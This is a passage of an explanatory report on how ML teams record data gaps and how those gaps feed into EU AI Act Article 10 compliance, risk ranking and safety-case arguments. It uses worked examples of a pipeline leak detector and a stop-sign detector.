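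A metadata file can exist without containing useful information. *Croissant Baker* (2026) found a retrievable Croissant metadata file for 426 of the 497 papers (85.7 per cent) in the 2025 data set track of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. NeurIPS made Croissant's responsible-AI fields compulsory for data set submissions in 2026. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) criticises the conference's earlier rules for requiring authors to describe their data but not to measure its quality. A required field on limitations could have the same weakness, since an author could complete it by writing only "English only".

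Data sets' download pages contain less about limits than the papers do. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, first published in 2023, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the pages of 100 popular data sets on four sites. Ninety-five described tasks that people had already used the data for, but only two described uses to avoid. Nineteen gave the collection period. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) studied the data cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, as they stood in March 2023. Only 7,433 of 24,065 data sets had a card with any content. In the cards of the 100 most downloaded data sets, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up 2.1 per cent of the text.

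Those two studies are old for this field, but *AdaQE-CG* (2026) also finds that limitations are under-represented in data cards. The contrast with the 85 of 88 papers is probably because reviewers expect an academic paper to discuss its limitations, while nobody reviews most download pages.

Documentation in medicine often lacks the details that would expose a gap. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 458 tasks from competitions held between 2018 and 2023, whose data researchers often reuse. For 43 per cent of the tasks, the documentation gave no information about the scanner or other device, so a hospital could not check whether its own was represented. Only 19 per cent adequately described the split between training and test data, and 74 per cent did not report how much the people labelling the images disagreed, which makes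 poorly understood conditions hard to spot. The data typically came from one medical centre and two devices.

Products on sale are not much better documented in public. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) covers the package inserts of all 20 AI radiology products that Japan's regulator had approved by the end of 2024. None gave the age, sex and nationality or ethnicity of the patients in the product's tests, and only three gave results by scanner manufacturer. One of those three products, which looks for lung nodules, produced 1.3 false alarms per patient on Canon scanners and 2.9 on Siemens ones, according to the review's table (its text gives the highest figure as 2.0).

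All of these studies are based on public documents, and none includes a count of gap records. Companies may keep much fuller records internally. The studies are still good evidence that someone who downloads a data set or buys a product usually has to look for the gaps without much help.

Software that drafts documentation may not help much either. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems that fill in the Croissant fields from a paper. The best scored 0.87 out of 1 for limitations but 0.25 for missing data, although the second score is based on only 11 papers. Its overall scores were lower for papers that left more fields undocumented, because it had to correctly identify that information was absent. A team could use such a tool to draft the descriptive parts of a gap record, but should check any claim about what is missing from the data.

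### What Article 10 requires

The EU AI Act is the clearest legal source of a duty to look for data gaps. Article 10 places this duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 10* page carries the text as amended in July 2026. Paragraph 2(h) requires a provider's data practices to include identifying any "relevant data gaps or shortcomings" that stand in the way of compliance with the Act, and to cover possible ways of addressing them.

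Read literally, the paragraph requires a provider to identify only the gaps that prevent compliance. It does not mention exposure, model behaviour, an owner or a review date. It also refers to how gaps "can be" addressed, without requiring the provider to finish addressing them.

Other parts of the Act broaden this requirement in practice. Paragraph 3 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Paragraph 4 adds that the data must take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. A serious gap within the intended use will often break one of these rules and so prevent compliance. The provider cannot lawfully sell a non-compliant system, so it would have to fix the gap or narrow the intended use.

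The difficult cases are gaps that nobody can fill. Suppose a provider has recorded every leak at its plant and still has only 5. The shortage may still prevent compliance, because paragraph 2(h) refers to the whole Regulation, which also requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust. The provider could argue that its data are as complete as possible, but with 5 leaks it could hardly show that its detector meets a demanding accuracy target. It is not yet known whether regulators will read the paragraph this way.

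A provider also can't tell whether a gap prevents compliance until it has assessed the gap. The safest course is to record every relevant gap, then note which ones threaten compliance and why the others do not. A provider that records only the gaps that threaten compliance will have no evidence that it considered the others.

The duty does not yet apply. It was mostly due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, delayed it, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Cars and aircraft have their own EU rules, so Article 10 does not apply to them directly, though EASA asks for similar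 evidence about data in its draft guidance.

Companies that use a high-risk system without developing it have a smaller duty. They must make sure that any input data they control suit the system's purpose. A plant that replaces a pump would therefore have good reason to tell the detector's provider, even though the provider keeps the gap record.

### The technical file and Spain's guidance

A provider must also keep technical documentation that shows how its system complies. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, which include datasheets on the origin, scope and main characteristics of the training data, and on how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned the data. The annex does not list a gap record, but it requires information on the system's limitations and foreseeable sources of risk, which a provider would struggle to write without knowing where its data were sparse.

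Spain's AI supervisor published one of the more detailed guides to Article 10 (AESIA, 2025), though it is not binding and predates the Omnibus. The guide treats paragraph 2(h) as part of measuring and improving data quality, and recommends an inventory of data problems. Each entry lists an identifier, the check that detected the problem, the person responsible for that check and the processes that affect the data. The provider and the people affected then rank the problems and agree on a plan to fix each one.

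This overlaps with a gap record, but the worked example, a system that recommends employees for promotion, deals with missing and inconsistent values. The checks count how many employees have a joining date and look for anyone recorded as leaving before they joined. A data set with no part-time staff could pass all of them. AESIA also lists representativeness and diversity among the other qualities a provider can measure, and it warns against collecting data from a single source.

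### EN 18284 and ISO/IEC 5259

European standards bodies are writing a more detailed standard for Article 10. If the Commission accepts it as a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it will have its system legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Davenport (2025), the convenor of the working group, outlined a June 2025 draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The draft had clauses on the governance of data sets, raw data, labels, release, maintenance and the independence of test data. None of the clause headings mentioned gaps, although the clauses themselves may.

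According to VDE's *Data requirements under the EU AI Act* (2026), the standard is EN 18284 and covers the quality and governance of data sets. In February 2026, VDE, a German technical association that sells consulting on the subject, still used the future tense, writing that the standard "will be the first choice" for showing compliance. A provider should check that the final version exists and that the Commission has accepted it before relying on it.

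ISO/IEC 5259, an international series on data quality for machine learning, is further along, with its five main parts published in 2024 and 2025. It requires the organisation to write a data specification and check that the specification captures everything the intended use requires, which is a better basis for a gap record than paragraph 2(h). Aiyankovil, Hernandez and Lewis (2024) compared the series with Article 10 in *Mapping Data Governance Requirements Between the European Union's AI Act* and found that some requirements matched fully and others only in part, and that the two texts sometimes defined the same terms differently. Following ISO/IEC 5259 is therefore useful preparation, but it does not bring the legal presumption by itself.

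### When the training data are undisclosed

Many developers start from a model that another company trained, and that company may not reveal what data it used and may provide little or no documentation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67 per cent of models on Hugging Face had a model card, and that the median card was 238 words long. Of 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), roughly 60 listed uses that the model was not suitable for.

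The developer can still fill in much of a gap record. It knows the model's name and version, the data it added in further training, the operating domain, the exposure and the possible harm. It can ask the supplier for more and record any refusal. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary that lists sources is unlikely to show how many images include a stop sign in snow.

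A published end date for the training data lets the developer record some conditions as absent. For example, data that end before September 2023 cannot include Welsh streets under the 20 mile-per-hour default introduced that month. A later end date would not prove that the data include such streets.

For most other conditions, the correct entry under "kind of gap" is "unknown", and only testing can show how the model behaves. Suppose the stop-sign team, which built its detector from a truck company's network, tests it on 400 signs in clear weather and 60 in snow. The detector misses 12 in clear weather (3 per cent) and 9 in snow (15 per cent). The true miss rate in snow could be anywhere from about 7 to 27 per cent, but even 7 per cent is above the clear-weather rate, which is enough to show a problem. The test doesn't show whether the truck company's data had no snowy images, or had them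 with bad labels, or whether the team's own training made the network worse in snow. The team can add snowy images and test again without knowing the cause.

A good score is harder to interpret, because the undisclosed data might include the test images, a particular risk with public data sets. That overlap would inflate the score, just as putting one bearing in both halves of a split would. The team can rule it out by testing on images taken after the supplier released the model.

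The main effect of undisclosed data is that teams have to do more testing. A team that can inspect its data can count the examples of each condition and concentrate its tests on conditions with few examples. Without those counts, every condition on the list is a possible gap. In the stop-sign table, rain and fog each have four levels, which makes 16 combinations. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 10 per cent in each combination, the team would need 29 separate signs per combination, or 464 in total, and the detector would have to find them all. Those tests cover only one of the 15 pairs of features, although the same signs could also count towards the other pairs if the team varied light, glare, damage and obscuration.

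## How recorded gaps change risk decisions and safety cases

A team with dozens of gap records cannot work on all of them at once, so it has to decide which gaps matter most and what it can still claim about the system while they are open. Both decisions depend on how much harm an error could do in the condition affected by each gap, how often the system meets that condition, and how strong the evidence is about the model's behaviour there.

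### Why the number of missing examples is a poor ranking

Suppose the team at another plant wants 299 independent test leaks in every condition, enough to support a miss rate below 1 per cent. It has four open gaps. Its detector caught all 29 test leaks at half load, and the team has no test leaks for the other three conditions:

| Condition | Test leaks missing | Share of the plant's leaks | Upper bound on miss rate | Most it can add to the overall miss rate | Relative harm of a missed leak | Score |
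|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted sensor | 299 | 5% | 100% | 5 points | 1 | 5 |
| Half load at night | 270 | 33% | 9.8% | 3.2 points | 1 | 3.2 |
| Cleaning, with workers beside the pipe | 299 | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1 points | 100 | 10 |
| Cold-water drain | 299 | 10% | 100% | 10 points | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Each gap's score is how much it could add to the miss rate, multiplied by the harm a missed leak could cause. If the team ranked the gaps by missing examples, three would tie for first, including the drain, where a missed leak only makes a puddle. If it ranked them by their effect on the miss rate alone, the drain would come first and cleaning last, although a leak during cleaning could kill someone.

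The harm figures are judgements, and changing them can change the ranking. If a missed leak during cleaning were 30 times as bad as an ordinary one instead of 100 times, its score would drop to 3, just below the score for half load. The team should therefore record each harm figure and the reason for it, so that a reviewer can try a different figure.

A bound of 100 per cent means that nobody has tested the detector in that condition, and it may turn out to work well. The first few tests are therefore the most valuable. If the detector caught 29 out of 29 leaks with a drifted sensor, the most that drift could add would fall from 5 points to 0.49, so the first 10 per cent of the missing examples would remove 90 per cent of the possible harm. Another 270 successes would remove only 0.44 points more.

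### The leak detector's overall miss rate

The same method gives a bound for the original leak detector. Suppose a new version misses at most 1 per cent of leaks with healthy sensors. Even with more frequent calibration, the pressure sensor is drifted for 5 per cent of operating time, and nobody has tested the new version on drifted readings. Without any evidence, the safe assumption is that it misses every leak during drift:

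0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%

Drift accounts for 5 of the 5.95 points, so more work on the detector's performance with healthy sensors would achieve little.

The plant then adds a check that compares the sensor with a second gauge. The check spots 90 per cent of drifted periods and hands them to inspectors, who miss 2 per cent of leaks. The bound during drift becomes 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 100% = 11.8%, and the overall bound falls to:

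0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 11.8% = 1.54%

The data still contain no examples of drift, but the gap can now cause much less harm. About a third of the remaining bound comes from drifted periods that the check misses.

False alarms hardly affect this bound. If the check also hands over to the inspectors in 5 per cent of the periods when the sensor works, the bound rises to 1.59 per cent. But the inspectors would then spend more than half of their time on periods when the sensor works, and they might become less careful.

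The 5 per cent exposure also needs evidence. If it came from 20 spot checks at random times, one of which found drift, the true share could be as high as 21.6 per cent. Without the second gauge, the bound on the miss rate would then be 22.4 per cent. Measuring the exposure more precisely may be the easiest way to lower that bound.

### When leaks and drift share a cause

Both calculations use the share of operating time with a drifted sensor, but the miss rate depends on the share of leaks that happen during drift. These shares are equal only if leaks are equally common with and without drift. They would differ if something caused both leaks and drift, such as an overheated pump room that weakened the pipe seals and made the sensor read high.

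Suppose 30 per cent of leaks happen during drift, although the sensor is drifted only 5 per cent of the time. The heat may also affect the second gauge, so that both drift together and the check sees no disagreement:

| Situation | Bound without the check | Bound with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of leaks happen during drift | 5.95% | 1.54% |
| 30% of leaks happen during drift | 30.7% | 4.24% |
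| 30% of leaks happen during drift, and the check spots only half of drifted periods | 30.7% | 16.0% |

The team can compare the dates of leaks with the sensor's calibration history, but 5 recorded leaks are too few to show how often leaks happen while the sensor is drifting. Even if none of the 5 did, the true share could be as high as 45 per cent. The engineers would also have to consider what makes the seals fail and what makes the sensors drift, and put the second gauge somewhere that does not get hot.

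*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a worked example about a small drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. The drone combines radio position reports, radar and a camera to detect other aircraft. Its safety argument assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one, but combining poorly calibrated sensors can amplify errors they share. In the example, this problem is reported in 15 of 100 test missions.

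The proposed treatment stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That should reduce glare, but it would not correct the poor calibration that, in the same example, makes the errors grow. Gohar and colleagues leave the problem open and list degradation of several sensors as a remaining risk.

### Six treatments and the evidence each needs

The check on the second gauge is one of six main ways to treat a gap:

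| Treatment | When it suits | Evidence before the team closes the record |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | The condition is common enough to record, or the team can stage it | The retrained model meets a limit set in advance, on real events it did not train on |
| Add synthetic data | Engineers know how the condition changes the input | Comparison with real examples, then a test on real events |
| Narrow the permitted use | Operators can tell when the condition is present | Records that operators kept to the limit, and evidence that the substitute method is safe |
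| Detect and hand over | A check can recognise the condition in time | Measured catch and false-alarm rates, and the miss rate of the people who take over |
| Redesign | Good evidence about the model is impractical to get | Tests of the changed system, and an analysis of causes that could disable old and new parts together |
| Accept | The remaining risk is small and further work would cost too much | A total risk below a limit set in advance, a signature from someone with the authority to refuse, and a review trigger |

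For the drifted sensor, 29 successful tests would give an overall bound of 1.44 per cent, slightly better than the 1.54 per cent from the check. But if the plant has 5 leaks a week and 5 per cent of them happen during drift, it would take more than two years to record 29 such leaks. The plant could install the check now and stage leaks on a test rig with a sensor that technicians have deliberately set wrong.

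Synthetic data would be even quicker, because engineers can add an offset to the sensor readings from recorded leaks. Like fault injection, this would not show how the plant's controls respond to a wrong reading, so the record should stay open until the detector has also caught real leaks with a drifted sensor.

Narrowing the permitted use works well for a condition that operators can see, such as half load. Operators can't follow an instruction not to use the detector while the sensor is drifted unless they have some way to notice drift. Leaks also continue while the detector is off, so the team has to include the operators' miss rate in the total.

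A redesign might replace the sensor with one that drifts less or add an alarm that works on a different principle, such as a moisture detector under the pipe. The team would have to repeat any tests that the change could affect.

If the team narrows the use, hands over to inspectors or accepts the risk, the record should move to "controlled" or "accepted" and keep its review trigger.

### Where a gap goes in a safety case

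These decisions feed into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It has a main claim at the top, narrower claims that support it, and evidence such as test reports at the bottom. A gap can enter the argument in four ways:

| Place in the argument | Wording for the drifted sensor |
|---|---|
| Limit on the claim | The 1% miss rate applies only while the sensor reads within 0.05 bar of the true pressure |
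| Stated assumption | No more than 5% of leaks happen while the sensor is drifted |
| Missing support | The claim that the detector works with a drifted sensor has no test results under it |
| Reason to doubt the claim | Heat may cause both leaks and drift |

Someone must enforce each limit and check that each assumption stays true. A claim that lacks support needs new evidence or must be weakened. A reason to doubt a claim needs an answer, even if every test so far has gone well.

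AMLAS includes a template for the data part of a safety case. The top claim is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. Two claims support it: that the data requirements are good enough, and that the data meet them. The team splits the second of these into one claim for each of the four AMLAS data properties, and supports each with validation results.

In the stop-sign example, the synthetic images of heavy rain can support the claim that the data are complete. The verification part of the argument needs separate evidence to show whether the detector finds signs in real heavy rain.

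A gap is harder to locate in a safety case when the requirements omit the missing condition. If the leak detector's requirements do not mention drift, the data can meet all of them without including any drifted readings, and the completeness claim will look sound. The fault is in the claim that the requirements are adequate, so a reviewer who checks only whether the data meet them will miss it.

AMLAS also has a log for assumptions about deployment, such as which sensors the system uses and what inputs it will receive. The assumption about leaks during drift belongs there. The safety case must then include an argument that the plant will detect and manage any violation of it. According to Paterson and colleagues, the wider system needs a way to recover, such as switching to another component or mode, if monitoring shows that the model no longer meets its safety requirements.

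### Assurance deficits

Safety engineers had a term for missing knowledge in a safety case before most of this work on machine learning was done. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011) call any "knowledge gap" that prevents total confidence an assurance deficit. The term also covers gaps that aren't about data, such as not knowing whether testers mistakenly tested the wrong version of the software.

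They recommend writing two linked arguments. The safety argument explains how the system controls each hazard, and the confidence argument gives reasons to believe the safety argument. For the leak detector, the safety argument would cite the test in which it caught 299 leaks. The confidence argument would address whether those leaks resemble the plant's real ones, so it would include the lack of drifted readings. When engineers mix the two, the combined argument tends to be long and its weak points are easy to miss.

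Engineers can reduce a deficit by changing the system's design, limiting how people operate it, adding an independent line of argument or producing more evidence. They can rarely remove every deficit, so Hawkins and colleagues consider one acceptable if significant evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist, or if the rest of the safety argument hardly depends on the point in doubt.

In their example, a word processor might have corrupted the design document for an insulin pump. Nobody has reported such faults in the word processor, and tests of the actual pump would reveal a mistake in the document. The deficit is acceptable on both grounds.

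Without the check, the drifted sensor fails both tests. Calculations for the single-sensor detector suggested that even a small upward drift would make it miss many leaks, so testing the detector might well produce evidence against the claim. The argument also depends heavily on how the detector behaves during drift, since drift accounts for most of the 5.95 per cent bound. Adding the check makes the argument depend less on that behaviour and more on the second gauge and the inspectors.

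Hawkins and colleagues also advise checking whether several lines of argument share a deficit. The plant might support its test results with a year of operation in which nobody found a missed leak. If the detector's alarms were the only way to find leaks, that year would not reveal leaks the detector missed during drift, so both lines of evidence would have the same weakness.

### Defeaters and residual doubts

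Assurance 2.0 is a later method in which engineers write their doubts into the safety case itself. A doubt that could overturn part of the case is called a defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) first proposed the method, partly because safety cases were "floundering" when engineers applied them to autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, distinguish three kinds of defeater by what they challenge. All three could apply to the leak detector:

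| Kind | What it challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | Inspectors found a leak that the detector had missed |
| Undermining | The evidence | Engineers disagree about which test windows show leaks |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The test results are correct, but every test leak came from a healthy sensor |

A condition missing from the data usually undercuts a claim, because the tests may be sound but cover too little. A poorly understood condition is more likely to undermine the evidence.

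The team can answer a defeater with a counterargument, for example by showing that drift never exceeds the detector's tolerance. If the doubt is justified, the team can add a missing assumption and evidence for it, or change the argument or the system. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), until the team resolves the doubt, the claim remains unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the main safety claim. A single unresolved doubt about drift therefore leaves the whole safety case incomplete.

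A team can also accept a defeater as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these doubts by risk, which is likelihood multiplied by consequences. The team cannot accept a significant doubt, but it can accept minor ones if it monitors their total, because many together can exceed the limit. A doubt is negligible only if even many of the same kind would pose little risk. For example, 30 gaps that could each add 0.05 points to the leak detector's miss rate could add 1.5 points in total, almost as much as the whole bound with the check in place.

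Their method for limiting the total resembles the exposure calculation. If C is the main claim, the probability that it is false satisfies:

P(not C) ≤ P(doubts that the argument covers every case) + P(doubts about evidence) + P(doubts about the reasoning)

To derive this, Bloomfield and Rushby replace unknown probabilities with 1, just as the leak calculation assumes that the detector misses every leak in an untested condition. Adding the probabilities is safe even if the doubts share a cause, but multiplying the probabilities that two protections fail is unsafe if the failures share a cause, as with the two gauges in the hot pump room.

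### One claim before and after the gap record

Before anyone recorded the gap, the leak detector's safety case might have contained this claim:

*The detector misses no more than 1 per cent of the plant's leaks.*

With the gap recorded and the check in place, it could become:

*The detector and inspectors together miss no more than 1.54 per cent of the plant's leaks, provided that no more than 5 per cent of leaks happen while the pressure sensor is drifted, the check spots at least 90 per cent of the drift affecting those leaks, and inspectors miss no more than 2 per cent of the leaks they take over. The detector misses no more than 1 per cent of other leaks.*

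The tests covered only healthy sensors, so they never supported the original claim, even though it sounds better. The revised claim allows more misses, lists checkable conditions, and keeps the possibility of a shared cause as a defeater. If the engineers later find that 30 per cent of leaks happen during drift, the revised claim no longer holds, and the bound rises to at least 4.24 per cent.

### Updating confidence while a car parks itself

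A safety case normally uses average conditions, but the risk may be much higher at a particular moment. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes recalculating confidence while the system runs. Its example is a self-driving car that must get from a drop-off area to a parking space without hitting pedestrians.

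The method starts with a hazard, such as failure to detect a pedestrian, and traces the conditions that could cause it. These conditions become measurable parts of the operating domain. For example, heavy rain starts at 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the worst grade of fog has visibility below 60 metres.

The engineers draw the causes as a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller events combine to produce a hazard. They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network, which stores the probability of each event given its causes. They also add the completeness of the data, the model's own uncertainty and the adequacy of its tests. When the car's sensors report rain, for example, the network updates the probability q that the detector is behaving safely, given the evidence e:

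P(q | e) = P(q, e) / P(e)

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. A script changed the weather around a simulated car with a camera and a laser scanner, and the network produced confidence scores as the car drove. They do not report whether the detector made more mistakes when the score was low. The demonstration shows that the parts can run together, but not that the scores are accurate.

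Experts supply the initial probabilities, though engineers can update them with data from simulations or operation. The method measures completeness by dividing the number of relevant scenarios by the total number of samples, so near-identical examples would inflate the result. When two causes must occur together, the method multiplies their probabilities, which is correct only if the causes are independent. A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause only if someone includes that cause in the network.

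The operating limits that the researchers derived from simulations also need checking. As printed, one rule puts the car outside its domain above about 44 kilometres an hour. Another puts it back inside above about 57 kilometres an hour if the rain is below a set rate and conditions are otherwise the same.

Linking hazards, operating conditions and live readings is still useful. For the leak detector, it could produce a confidence score that falls as the time since calibration increases. Before using this score to decide when inspectors take over, the plant would need to show that low scores coincide with missed leaks.

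### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

A critic could object that a figure such as 5.95 per cent is more precise than the team's knowledge justifies, because nobody knows how the detector behaves with a drifted sensor. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes calculating confidence as a research topic and expects many teams to judge it qualitatively instead, for example as "adequate". Bloomfield and Rushby also attach little significance to the exact values in their own tool. They use the values mainly to compare parts of an argument and see where doubts could matter.

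The 5.95 per cent figure is an upper bound, not an estimate. The calculation assumes that the detector misses 100 per cent of leaks during drift because nobody has tested it under those conditions. This is not a prediction that it will miss every leak. Writing "adequate" instead would hide the same assumptions without making them more certain.

The calculation also works in reverse. If the plant can tolerate a miss rate of 2 per cent, the check must spot at least 81 per cent of drift, assuming the other figures are right. To support that at 95 per cent confidence, it would have to spot 14 out of 14 independent drifted periods. The engineers then have a specific test to run, so they don't have to argue about whether the true figure is 90 or 92 per cent.

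This reply works only for conditions on the list, because nobody can measure exposure to a condition they haven't thought of. If 3 per cent of leaks happen in such conditions, the bound rises from 1.54 to about 4.5 per cent, and the team could not tell from its records. So the critic is right about the decimals and about any claim to cover every condition. The team should report "about 1.5 per cent in the conditions we have listed" and explain why it thinks the list is good.

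### The objection that a long list becomes a licence to deploy

The other objection is that a team could carefully record 80 gaps, have a manager mark them all as accepted, and release the system as planned. After an accident, the company could point to the list as proof of diligence.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) identifies three weaknesses in current practice: confirmation bias, work done after the design is finished, and safety cases that are only a paperwork exercise. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out, misclassifies or selectively includes doubts to make its case look stronger. They admit that their own structured cards do not remove this risk.

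Counting answered doubts can hide how serious the unanswered ones are. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure called Baconian probability, which reports how many of a case's defeaters, or doubts about the case, have been resolved. A case with 19 of 20 defeaters resolved scores 19|20, whether the remaining one is a trivial point or a drifted sensor. A team could improve the score by adding easy doubts and answering them.

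Supporters of recording gaps can reply that a record also makes it easier to refuse a release. If the plant sets a limit of 2 per cent in advance, a detector with a bound of 5.95 per cent fails, however well the team has described its gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby want the evaluators of a safety case to finish with a "sentencing statement" that gives their own judgement and explains why they believe it is sound. It is harder to write this statement without thinking than to sign a list, because the suggested contents include the doubts the evaluators explored and the evidence that could prove them wrong.

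Strict rules can encourage a team to record fewer gaps. If every open record can delay the release, engineers have a reason not to look for more gaps. An independent assessor should therefore review the team's records and also search the maintenance logs, incident reports and test data for conditions the team left out.

The objection is strongest when the recorded gaps have no effect on decisions. An assessor can check this by asking which gaps led to a design change, a limit on use, a new test or a delay. If none of the 80 did, the list gives no reason to trust the system.
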